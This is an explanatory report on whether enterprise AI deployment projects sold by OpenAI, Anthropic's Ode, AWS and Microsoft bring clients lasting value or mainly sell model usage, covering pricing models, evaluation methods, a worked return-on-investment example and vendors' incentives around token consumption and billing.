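# Do enterprise AI deployment projects bring clients lasting value, or mainly sell model usage?

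## How enterprise AI deployment projects work and who sells them

In an enterprise AI deployment project, a business pays outside engineers to design, build and install an AI system in its operations. That business is the client, and the vendor is the company that sells the project, the underlying model, or both. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft each set up or backed a large unit for this work, much of which businesses used to buy from consultancies.

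Many of these vendors can earn money for building a system and again each time it runs. This raises the question of whether such projects leave clients better off for years or mainly sell model usage.

Enterprise AI deployment projects could plausibly bring clients lasting value or mainly sell model usage. A general-purpose model has no built-in information about a particular insurer's claims files or who at the insurer may open them, and many businesses employ nobody who can connect a model to their records and access rules. An engineer who does this may leave behind a system that saves money long afterwards. But a vendor that charges for usage is paid whenever the system runs, whether or not it was worth running. Its engineers therefore have some reason to use a model where ordinary software would do, and to build in a way that makes it expensive to change vendors later (lock-in). The two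 outcomes can also occur together, since a system that handles half of a company's customer queries well will use a lot of model time because it is useful. High usage alone therefore doesn't show whether the client gets lasting value, which is what matters to it. Lasting value is the client's gain over what would have happened otherwise, after all costs, that continues once the builders have left.

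### What the client pays for

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and its cost is mainly computing. Clients rarely run the strongest models on their own machines. Instead, their software sends a request over the internet to the vendor's application programming interface (API). The vendor's computers do the inference and return the answer, and the vendor counts the input and output tokens.

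If a hypothetical insurer's system reads a 4,000-token claim file and writes a 500-token summary 10,000 times a day, it processes 45 million tokens daily. Adding a second model call to check each summary against its file roughly doubles that volume. The vendor counts the same number of tokens whether the claims staff rely on the summaries or ignore them.

Vendors can charge for these projects in four ways. Under per-seat pricing, the client pays a set amount, usually monthly, for each employee with access. Under usage-based pricing, the client pays for model use, usually per million tokens. A fixed project fee covers the building work, however many hours it takes. Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays for a defined result, such as a resolved customer query.

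Real contracts mix these pricing models. Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), charges fixed prices based on outcomes for its deployment work. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, reports that most clients of Ode, the firm that Anthropic backs, pay a fixed fee. In November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* described AI developers and their private equity partners as still working out how to charge. Unless the contract bundles running costs with the fixed fee for building the system, the client keeps paying for inference after the engineers leave.

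### An engagement from start to finish

OpenAI (2026) described a typical project when it launched its deployment business in May. Engineers start with a diagnostic, a study of where AI could create the most value in the company. They then work with the client's leadership and the teams who do the work to choose a few workflows (repeated chains of tasks, such as checking an invoice or answering a complaint). Working inside the client's organisation, the engineers design, write, test and install the system, and connect the model to the client's data, tools, controls and business processes. The goal is a system that staff can use reliably in day-to-day work.

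Connecting the model to a client's systems turns a general product into a custom one. Rijo (2026), in *Forward-deployed engineer*, lists the obstacles: data sits in old systems, workflows differ from company to company, and security rules stop outside tools from connecting. Somebody has to write the connecting code, and somebody has to decide which records the system may read, which actions need a person's approval and what to log.

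Testing needs its own effort because a language model can give wrong answers that read fluently. Engineers build sets of test cases, known as evals, and score the system against them as they change it. At the Spanish bank BBVA, for example, a team had spent months on an application for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) review the output of others. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to Zhao (2026), who relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. BBVA is a founding partner in OpenAI's deployment business, so it is not a neutral source, and higher accuracy does not necessarily mean higher profit. The new design very probably also used more tokens, because each reviewing agent adds model calls.

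Projects vary a good deal in length. Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's in-house deployment engineers, puts them at anything from months to years, with one to five engineers in a team, in Zhao's account. AWS works in cycles of roughly 45 days with five or six engineers per client, as Quartz (2026) reported. (The company's own announcement promises to cut deployments "from months to days", which 45 days fits only loosely.)

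The handover matters most for lasting value, and Amazon describes it in more detail than OpenAI. The client's engineers are supposed to progress from watching, to building alongside the AWS team, to running the system alone. The client keeps the finished system, its documentation, operating instructions and a structured map of the company's data that the agents consult. Some AI agents also remain, and CIO Dive reports that AWS expects them to help the client carry on after the AWS engineers leave. Amazon announced this plan at launch, so it doesn't show how often clients become self-sufficient.

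### The forward deployed engineer

The vendor's engineers who build the system inside the client's organisation are called forward deployed engineers. The role began at Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose early customers were intelligence and defence agencies. Even a demonstration for such a customer could take weeks of security clearances and non-disclosure agreements, so Palantir sent engineers to work on site. Shyam Sankar, now the company's chief technology officer, says he coined the term in 2007, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz places it in 2011, and Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, gives the early 2010s.

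Palantir's product engineers, called "Devs", each worked on one capability for many customers. Its forward deployed engineers, called "Deltas", each handled many capabilities for a single customer, and until 2016 they outnumbered the ordinary software engineers. That year Palantir launched Foundry, a general platform that Rijo says absorbed much of what the Deltas had built for individual clients. The custom work had also served as product research, and vendors still use it that way. According to Engineering Leadership, a newsletter that interviewed Jarvis, OpenAI plans to keep its in-house team fairly small and focused on insights for its products and research, and wants the separate deployment business to grow instead.

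The job also involves selling. Orosz describes it as a mixture of software, sales and platform engineering, and notes that many start-ups offer a forward deployed engineer to customers who are undecided about a product. In one advertisement, the financial software company Ramp asks the engineer to help "close exciting deals". This creates a difficulty, because the person best placed to tell a client that a workflow needs no AI model may have helped to sell the client one. OpenAI's criteria for success are more mixed. Its *Forward Deployed Engineer* advertisement for London lists adoption in production, which is close to usage; measurable impact on workflows, which is closer to the client's gain; and test feedback that changes OpenAI's own product and model plans.

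Job postings for these engineers rose more than 800% in nine months of 2025, according to data from the job site Indeed cited by Rijo. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, puts their pay above $188,000 a year. At that salary, six engineers cost about $140,000 for 45 days, before overheads. A vendor can recover the money from the project fee or from the client's later purchases. Joe Schmidt, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, titled a June 2025 essay on AI start-ups "Trading Margin for Moat", meaning thinner profits now in exchange for a position that competitors find hard to attack.

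### Why the vendors say clients need them

Vendors give much the same explanation, that businesses have access to capable models but struggle to turn trials into working systems. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, Nicholas Lin, an Anthropic product head, described a "big gap" between what AI can do and the value the market gets from it. Ode's chief executive, Chris Taylor, said in the launch statement published by Hellman & Friedman (2026) that companies see the potential but "the challenge is making it real". Microsoft describes customers as past the experimental stage and now intent on showing a return, which many companies are struggling to do, according to Fortune (2026). Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, says most enterprise AI pilots never reach production.

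Most of these claims come from sellers describing a need for what they sell. Their diagnosis may still be right, but it doesn't show whether the projects bring clients lasting value or mainly sell model usage, because a stalled pilot gives the client nothing and the vendor very little usage to bill. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to strengthen business adoption as they prepared to sell shares to the public. They would have wanted stalled pilots to reach production whether they meant to improve their clients' finances or their own.

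It is less clear whether a model developer is the right company to close the gap. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says the AI laboratories are technically strong but lack access to boards and senior executives, and can't discuss in depth how to reshape a business. According to Zhao, OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy. OpenAI has also committed $150 million to a network of partners that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture, consultancies that advise senior executives on reshaping their businesses.

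### The main sellers in 2026

Four units launched between May and July.

| Seller | Launch | Owner | Announced money | Who sells the model usage | Source for the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | 11 May | OpenAI has a majority and control; outside investors hold the rest | More than $4 billion | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Ode with Anthropic | Announced 4 May, named 15 July | Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and other investors | $1.5 billion | Anthropic, and rivals where Ode uses their models | Dina |
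| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | 30 June | Amazon | $1 billion | AWS, along with cloud computing | Amazon |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 2 July | Microsoft | $2.5 billion | Microsoft, along with cloud computing | Microsoft |

The OpenAI Deployment Company has the clearest link between deployment work and model usage, because OpenAI controls it and sells the models its engineers deploy. It began with an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with about 150 specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that a later deal for Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir, took the number of specialists into the hundreds. In July the company was still choosing its first clients and favoured long-standing OpenAI customers.

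The Deployment Company's 19 partners bring customers as well as capital. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, alongside Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield, and the investment and consulting partners together sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Private equity firms buy companies to improve and resell them, so they can steer the companies they own towards a vendor in which they hold a stake. The investor then has an interest in both the buyer and the seller, so it also loses if its own company pays for a system that does nothing. Consultancies are in a similar position. Bain & Company, a separate firm from Bain Capital, advises private equity clients, owns a share of the Deployment Company, delivers projects jointly with it and offers those clients priority access (Bain & Company, 2026).

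Ode is more independent of its model developer. Blackstone (2026), the investment firm, described it at its founding as a standalone entity with Anthropic's engineers placed inside its team. The three lead partners, including Anthropic, committed around $300 million each, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter relaying the *Wall Street Journal*. On those figures Anthropic supplied about a fifth of the money, though its share of the votes may differ. Apollo, General Atlantic, Goldman Sachs, Sequoia Capital and others also invested. Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a start-up it acquired in May, and had about 160 senior engineers by late August, by Parekh's account. After taking its name in July, it also bought Casper Studios, another AI services firm, according to CRN's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*. Its founders call their approach "Claude-first",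 after Anthropic's model, but they use rival models where Claude isn't suitable, and Anthropic then loses the usage revenue.

Anthropic may soon have a second such firm. It plans to launch a European consultancy with the private equity firm Hg by the end of 2026, with offices in London and Berlin, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies declined to comment.

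The AWS and Microsoft units are divisions of their parent companies, and both parents earn money from more than token sales. The systems AWS engineers build run in the client's own AWS account, which gives the client control over its data and code and lets AWS bill for computing as long as the system operates. Constellation Research notes that part of the $1 billion consists of cash and credit investments, so not all of it goes to engineers' wages. AWS says it has thousands of workers for these projects and will fill the roles by both hiring and moving existing staff.

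Microsoft advertises that clients can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft itself or open-source developers without being tied to one. This reduces lock-in to a model but does less to reduce lock-in to Microsoft's platform, which clients use to manage whichever model they pick. It is also unclear how much Microsoft is committing. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which follows the company, reports from its sources that the Frontier Company looks like a reorganization of existing consulting and technical groups, and that the $2.5 billion may or may not be new money. Microsoft says the unit has 6,000 "industry and engineering experts", while Directions on Microsoft describes the staff as engineers and salespeople.

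Other vendors have done the same. Google Cloud advertised 59 engineering jobs for a unit of this kind, and Accenture planned a practice with Microsoft. In August, IBM agreed to bring OpenAI-trained forward deployed engineers into its consulting business (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*). Capgemini, McKinsey and Bain & Company are now investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company, so even consultancies that sell no model of their own may not give disinterested advice on whether a client needs one.

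## How to measure whether a project pays off and keeps paying

Vendors, their investors and many consultancies have a stake in these projects, so a client needs its own way to judge them. To find out whether a project brings lasting value, the client has to choose the right result to measure, estimate what would have happened without the AI system, count every cost, and measure again after the engineers leave.

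### From use to profit

Clients can measure an AI system at four levels:

- Use is how much staff or customers run the system, in active users, queries or tokens.
- Time saved is how much faster a person finishes one task, such as drafting a reply.
- Process output is how much finished work of acceptable quality the whole process delivers, such as claims settled per week.
- Profit is the extra revenue or lower spending that reaches the accounts, minus what the system costs.

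Usage is the easiest thing to measure because vendors already count it for billing. For about two years, many companies treated usage as progress and pushed employees to use the biggest models as heavily as possible. *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls this "tokenmaxxing". But heavy usage can also mean that employees need four attempts to get a usable answer. Low usage is no better as a target, since a model that uses ten times the tokens is the better buy if its result is worth a hundred times as much, as Storment notes in *Token Economics* (2026), an article for the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage technology spending.

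Time saved is closer to what the client wants, but it is hard to turn into money. The British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and found that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026). A letter published by the UK Parliament asked how that figure, which its writers presumed was self-reported, had been calculated, and whether the benefits of the saved time would exceed the costs. The trade publication Verdict pointed out that none of the roughly £50 million of value in the trial was a cash saving, and cited the analyst Gavin Sneddon, who counts saved time as added value rather than a saving.

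It is unsafe to assume that an employee who saves an hour with AI produces an hour's more work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports workers' estimates of how AI had changed their working time and their output. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.008. That figure may understate the link, because workers' guesses are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The researchers also expect output to rise as people gain experience.

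Speeding up one task can also leave the whole process no faster. Suppose AI lets a team draft 150 reports a day instead of 100, but its reviewers can still check only 100. The team still delivers 100 reports a day, and the review backlog grows by 50 a day. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a worse case, in which reviewers miss some errors that return later as correction work. The typical task then gets faster, but overall waiting times rise sharply. Good work also becomes harder to recognise, because clear writing is a less reliable sign of quality when a model produced it. A client can detect these delays by timing each case from arrival to final closure, including rework, instead of averaging the minutes saved on drafts.

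Whether higher output becomes profit depends on what managers do with it. In *The Government Efficiency Framework*, the UK government separates savings that release cash from those that don't. In its example, ten staff answer 100 queries an hour, and a new IT system raises that to 150. If the department keeps all ten, the public gets more answers but spending stays the same. To release cash, the department would have to hold output at 100 queries an hour and cut the budget, which at the new speed means employing about seven people.

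A company gains from saved time if it has 150 queries to answer, or if it can grow without hiring, but not if it has only 100 queries and ten people with spare time. The UK government estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion is lower costs. The other £5.2 billion is productivity, so its value depends on how departments use the time.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

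A client that never recorded how its old process performed will tend to credit the AI with any later improvement, even one that came from a change in the market. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) calls these wrongly credited gains "phantom benefits". To avoid them, the client should record volumes, times, error rates and costs before the vendor's engineers change anything, and then make a comparison that separates the AI's effect from other changes.

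The comparison is usually strongest when the client randomly chooses which employees, offices or cases get the AI system. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike on average, so the system is the likely cause of any clear difference in results. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, written for public services, recommends that evaluators consider experiments first, because software makes it easy to control who has access and when. If everyone must have access, evaluators can randomise when each person gets it, or randomly choose who receives training and encouragement to use it. A small team can switch the system on and off on random days, though repeatedly changing methods may affect how people work.

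An experiment can still mislead if the groups affect each other. When both groups draw work from one queue, staff with the AI may take the easy cases and leave the hard ones to the comparison group, which then looks slower than it otherwise would. Results from a short trial may also fade or improve with practice.

Random assignment also can't make up for measuring the wrong thing. In one of the UK guidance's invented cases, civil servants with an AI tool take 3 hours 15 minutes to write a briefing note, while those without it take 4 hours 55 minutes, at almost the same quality. But both groups write about five notes each, so the time saved per note doesn't increase output.

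In another invented case, officers who use AI to spot fraud reject 10% of grant applications, compared with 5% without it, and applicants get the same share of rejections overturned in both groups. For the same number of applications, officers using AI therefore make twice as many wrongful rejections, and someone has to correct each one. Yet the guidance treats the equal share as a sign that the extra rejections didn't affect more legitimate applicants.

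In a staggered rollout, some branches get the system months before others. Evaluators compare the change in results at the early branches with the change at those still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences. If an early branch goes from 100 to 130 cases a day while a waiting branch goes from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 20 cases a day, not 30. The method assumes that results at both branches would have changed by the same amount without the AI. That assumption can fail if managers start with their best-run branch, which might have improved more anyway. Choosing the order at random removes this bias, and checking whether the branches' results moved together in earlier years can help reveal it.

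A client can also keep a held-out group after launch, for example by sending a random 5% of cases through the old process. This lets it measure for years whether the project still adds value. But the client gives up the savings on those cases, and a small group gives an imprecise estimate. The comparison can also become unfair to the old process over time if the few people still doing the work by hand get out of practice or nobody updates their tools.

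Before-and-after comparison is cheap but the easiest method to get wrong, because it mixes the AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. In the UK guidance's example, a government department adds an AI chatbot to its website two months after overhauling the whole site. Users are then more satisfied and call the help centre less. The evaluators look at the timing of each change, survey users and interview the website team, and conclude that the chatbot contributed. This kind of investigation can make a causal claim more credible, but it doesn't give a precise figure for an investment calculation.

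In the chatbot example, the AI replaced a simpler chatbot that nobody had updated with the site's new information, so comparing the two overstates the AI's advantage. A client considering a $3 million custom system should compare it with both the current process and the best cheaper option the client would realistically use instead, which might be ordinary software or a clearer help page.

### The full cost of ownership

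*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) proposes this accounting for a single workflow:

net value = labour time saved + errors avoided + extra revenue − computing − tools − human oversight − expected loss from errors

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. If a system makes a $50,000 mistake once in 10,000 cases, the expected loss is $5 a case, which could cancel much of the saving on a task that costs $12 by hand. The paper hypothesizes that oversight and expected losses often dominate in financial services.

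The formula has no separate entry for building the system or leaving it. Over a project's whole life the client pays for:

- the build fee, plus the time its own staff spend on the project
- tokens, including those the system uses on failed attempts
- human checking, such as approvals, exceptions and audits
- maintenance, which includes monitoring, repairs and the databases and other computing around the model
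- model changes, when staff must retest the system and rewrite its instructions for a new model
- exit, meaning the work of moving data, rebuilding elsewhere and running two systems during the switch.

*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* says companies often count only development and deployment costs when they calculate returns, and ignore continuing costs. The FinOps Foundation's *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs* says the infrastructure around the model often makes up 40% to 60% of total spending on an AI feature, and none of that appears on the model provider's invoice. It also warns that the best model for a job can change every few months, so companies have to keep paying to retest. Companies have no shared method for adding up these costs. The Linux Foundation, which supports shared technology projects, launched the Tokenomics Foundation in August 2026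 to develop one, with Storment as executive director.

Cost per unit makes these totals easier to judge, provided the client chooses the right unit. The FinOps Foundation's *Unit Economics* separates measures of resource efficiency, such as cost per token, from business measures, such as cost per case resolved. One can improve while the other worsens. Suppose one model costs $1.00 per attempt and resolves 80% of cases, while another costs $0.70 and resolves 50%. The second model is cheaper per attempt but costs $1.40 per resolved case, compared with $1.25 for the first, even before counting the cost of handling the failures. For this reason, the FinOps Foundation recommends dividing the total cost, including failed runs, by the number of results that meet the quality standard.

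Even a good unit cost may leave out the cost of building the system. The UK government, for instance, excludes the cost of transformation when it calculates cost per transaction for digital services. The resulting figure shows whether a service is cheap to run, but not whether it repaid the investment.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company handles 500,000 customer cases a year, each costing $12 in staff labour. It pays $3 million for an AI system that closes 200,000 of them a year. Customers reopen 20,000 of those, which staff then handle at the usual cost, so the system saves labour on 180,000 cases, worth $2.16 million a year. Tokens cost $0.40 million a year and upkeep, including human checking, costs $0.46 million, leaving a net gain of $1.30 million a year.

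At that rate the company recovers its $3 million in about two years and four months. But money that arrives later is worth less, because the company could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.30 million received in a year's time is worth about $1.18 million today. Adding up the discounted gains and subtracting the build cost gives the net present value. Over three years, in millions of dollars, it is:

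−3 + 1.30/1.1 + 1.30/1.1² + 1.30/1.1³ ≈ +0.23

Over five years it is about +$1.93 million. The project pays off, but only barely over three years, and small changes in the assumptions turn it into a loss.

| Assumption | Yearly net gain | Value over three years | Value over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $1.30m | +$0.23m | +$1.93m |
| Token use triples | $0.50m | −$1.76m | −$1.10m |
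| Only half the labour saving becomes money | $0.22m | −$2.45m | −$2.17m |
| A better help page would have resolved 30,000 of the cases anyway | $0.94m | −$0.66m | +$0.56m |

Tripled token use is a plausible risk. The FinOps Foundation notes that an agent stuck in a loop, or standing instructions that double in length, can use up a month's budget in a day. Storment reports that the telecoms company AT&T went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it deployed multi-agent systems. Some of that growth may have come from useful extra work. In the invented company, the extra tokens close no more cases. The client loses $1.76 million over three years, while the vendor's usage revenue rises from $0.40 million to $1.20 million a year.

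The company loses the most when half the labour saving never turns into lower spending or other income, but the vendor still earns as much as it would have if the project had gone to plan. The problem would not show up in the vendor's invoices or its count of closed cases. To break even, the company must convert about 96% of the labour saving over three years, or about 76% over five.

The unit costs support the same conclusion. Tokens cost $2.00 for each case the AI closes, well below the $12 used for comparison. The cost rises to $4.78 after adding upkeep and counting only the cases that stay closed, and to about $11.48 after also spreading the build cost over three years with the 10% return included.

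All of these figures assume that the system works. *AI Strategy* (2026) recommends making separate estimates of a project's value if it succeeds, its chance of success and the investment it needs, so that a team can argue for a large potential gain without pretending that it is certain. If failure here means losing the whole $3 million, the project needs a 61% chance of success to break even over five years and a 93% chance over three, though the client would lose much less if it found the fault in a cheap pilot.

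### Whether the gain lasts

The hypothetical project earns most of its value in years four and five, long after a typical team of engineers has left. The UK government counts a saving as sustainable only if it is at least as large in every later year. An investor would not need such a strict test, since a shrinking gain can still repay the project's cost. If the yearly gain of $1.30 million shrank by a fifth each year, the project would lose about $0.33 million over three years but make about $0.45 million over five.

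A client can check whether a project's gains last by repeating its original measurement six and twelve months after the engineers leave, ideally against a held-out group. The UK government recommends repeating full evaluations at regular intervals after rollout, because AI systems and the ways people use them keep changing. It also advises evaluators to record which model they tested. Without that record, a client may rely on last year's result for a system that now runs on a different model.

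The system also needs maintenance. The FinOps Foundation's *Unlocking AI Business Value with FinOps* warns that models often need continual tuning as data and users' behaviour change, and that reliance on outside vendors raises costs and reduces in-house expertise. Amazon promises that its clients' engineers will eventually run their systems alone. A client can test such a promise before the final payment by having its own staff repair a broken connection, change a business rule and rerun the test cases while the vendor's engineers only watch. If its staff can't do this, the client should add a support contract to its yearly costs.

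Being able to change models is a separate skill, and it limits lock-in. To measure it, the client can run its test cases on a rival's model and record how much accuracy drops and how many days of work it takes to restore it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) suggests asking what a pilot teaches the company that would still be useful with another model or vendor, and how much of each improvement in AI the system can use without the company paying to build it again. Switching can cost enough to change whether a project pays off. If the invented company had to spend $0.5 million to switch at the end of year three, its three-year gain of $0.23 million would become a loss of about $0.14 million.

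The easiest test for outsiders to observe is whether a client renews at full price after any credits and introductory discounts have run out. A client that keeps paying presumably thinks the system is worth its running cost. But it may be staying because leaving would cost more, so a renewal is stronger evidence of value when the client has shown that it could switch.

Even when a client renews freely and with good information, the renewal doesn't show that the whole project paid off. In the case where only half the labour saving becomes money, the system still brings in $0.22 million a year more than it costs to run. Since the company can't get its $3 million back, it is right to renew, but it will still have lost $2.45 million over three years. The most useful decision therefore comes before the main build. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* recommends that a client decide in advance which observable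 result would turn a pilot into a full deployment and which would end it.

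## What inference costs and pricing contracts reward

A client moving from a pilot to a full deployment must agree with the vendor on how to pay. The vendor's engineers make most of the design choices that determine the running cost, and under usage-based pricing the vendor earns more when that cost is higher. Other contracts remove this incentive but create different ones.

### What drives the cost of inference

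A larger model does more calculation for each token, so developers usually charge more for it. Output also costs more than input, because a model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. The list prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* for its newest model, the October version of its *Pricing* for its other models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* for the flagship OpenAI released in September.

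| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) notes that users pay for these tokens but never see them. A 500-token answer from Fable 5.2 costs $0.02. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the same answer costs $0.22.

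AI agents add a further cost, because an agent works in turns and usually sends the model the whole history of the task each time. *The Harness Effect* (2026) shows that total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If each turn adds m tokens, then k turns submit:

m × (1 + 2 + … + k) = m × k(k + 1)/2

An agent that adds 2,000 tokens per turn submits 110,000 input tokens over 10 turns, but 1.64 million over 40.

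Caching can remove most of this cost. The vendor stores text that the model has already processed and charges much less to read it again. On Fable 5.2, the input for those 40 turns costs $13.12 without caching and about $0.95 if every repeated token comes from the cache, plus any surcharge for storing the text. The discount applies only when a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so an engineer who puts the current time in the first line loses the discount.

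Because of these discounts, token counts are a poor guide to the bill. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down coding agents' spending at list prices for the model Kimi K3. Cached input made up at least 90% of the tokens. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but half or slightly more of the cost.

The choice of model and speed matters as much. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait for a batch and doubles them for fast mode. Per token, Fable 5.2 in fast mode costs 16 times as much as Sonnet 5.5 in a batch. Two engineers could therefore build systems that do the same job equally well but cost the client very different amounts.

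The bill is hard to predict even after the design is finished. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 software repair tasks, four times each. The agents used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat about code. The most expensive run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The models' forecasts of their own token usage were also poor. They were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual usage was at most 0.39.

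### Falling prices and rising token use

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* (2025) estimates a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The figures in *The Price of Progress* are lower partly because they include the cost of the whole test, and newer models use more tokens.

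But the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length. *The Headless Firm* (2026) compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which using fuel more efficiently leads people to burn more of it. If the price per token falls by a factor of five and a new design uses ten times as many tokens, the bill doubles.

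Whether a client's costs fall therefore depends on what it does with better models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of a given level of ability falls so quickly. That should hold for a client whose task stays the same, such as sorting invoices, but only if it changes models. Anthropic's October price list still showed Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 for input and $75 for output, nearly four times the price of the newer Opus 5.5. If nobody has retested a client's system since launch, the client keeps paying the old price.

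### Why a vendor may prefer more tokens than the client

Suppose a system uses q tokens a year and brings the client value V(q). The client pays a price p per token and a fee F for the project. The vendor spends c per token on computing and K on building the system. Over one year:

client's gain = V(q) − pq − F

vendor's profit = (p − c)q + F − K

Once the client and vendor agree on the fee, extra tokens help the client only if they are worth more than their price, p. The vendor earns p − c on each token either way. A client that chose q itself would stop when the last token was worth exactly p, but a vendor interested only in this year's profit would keep adding tokens for as long as the client stayed.

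In the invented example below, a million tokens cost the client $10 and the vendor $4. The table leaves out the fee and the build cost, which are the same for all three designs.

| Design | Tokens a year | Value to client | Token bill | Client's gain | Vendor's profit on tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call per case | 20 billion | $1.50m | $0.20m | $1.30m | $0.12m |
| A second call checks the first | 40 billion | $1.75m | $0.40m | $1.35m | $0.24m |
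| Several agents debate each case | 100 billion | $1.85m | $1.00m | $0.85m | $0.60m |

The client does best with the checking call, and the vendor does best with the debating agents. Switching from the checking call to the debating agents costs the client $0.50 million a year but brings the vendor only $0.36 million. The other $0.14 million goes to computing that isn't worth its cost. The client could easily miss this loss, because even with the debating agents it gains $0.85 million over having no AI. To notice it, the client would have to test the expensive design against a cheaper one.

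Usage beyond what the client wants can still be worth more than it costs to produce. If a million extra tokens cost $4 to produce and add $7 of value, they create a net gain, even though a client who pays $10 for them loses $3. The vendor's engineer could also pick the debating agents in good faith, if their only goal is the highest accuracy or they never see the token bill.

Competition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco and colleagues model a market in which vendors choose how much computing to use for each answer. In their example, one vendor can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and charges 25% above cost. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. After paying, the user gains more from the cheaper answer (about $1.09, versus $0.55), but the vendor earns more from the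 expensive one ($0.25, versus about $0.06).

The only rival in the example offers the user at most about $0.38, so the user stays with the first vendor either way, and the vendor provides the expensive answer. More generally, the researchers prove that when users always choose the best offer, the leading vendor increases its computing as far as it can while still beating any rival's best possible offer. A close rival would leave it little room to increase computing.

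They then estimated the loss using small open models and standard tests, and found that total benefit to users and vendors could have been up to 19% higher than in the market outcome. That figure depends on their assumptions about vendors' margins and the dollar value of accuracy, so it doesn't measure waste in real deployment projects.

A client can also overrule the vendor by changing the system's settings. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, model a vendor that sets a price and a default amount of reasoning. The user can keep the default, choose another amount or leave. If changing the default takes no effort, the user always gets the amount it prefers. If the user values the convenience of keeping the default, the vendor can move the default away from that amount, as long as the user loses less than that convenience is worth.

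That convenience is probably large for many clients of deployment projects. They hired outside engineers because they had few of their own, and they would have to rerun all the test cases to reduce an agent's reasoning safely. The model also assumes that the user knows exactly how accuracy changes with reasoning, which few clients do. But it does include that the vendor benefits from accurate answers, which bring users back, and loses from slow ones, so the vendor doesn't simply choose the longest reasoning that the client will tolerate.

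### Research on billing by the token

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines a cruder problem, whether vendors could bill for tokens dishonestly. There are several ways to divide the same text into tokens. In the paper's example, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the vendor could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge. The user sees the text and the bill, but not which tokens the model generated.

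Under a fixed price per token, a vendor that reports more tokens for the same answer earns more without spending more to generate it. One safeguard would be to make vendors disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that unusual ways of splitting the text into tokens would stand out. Finding the split with the most tokens that still looks plausible is provably NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

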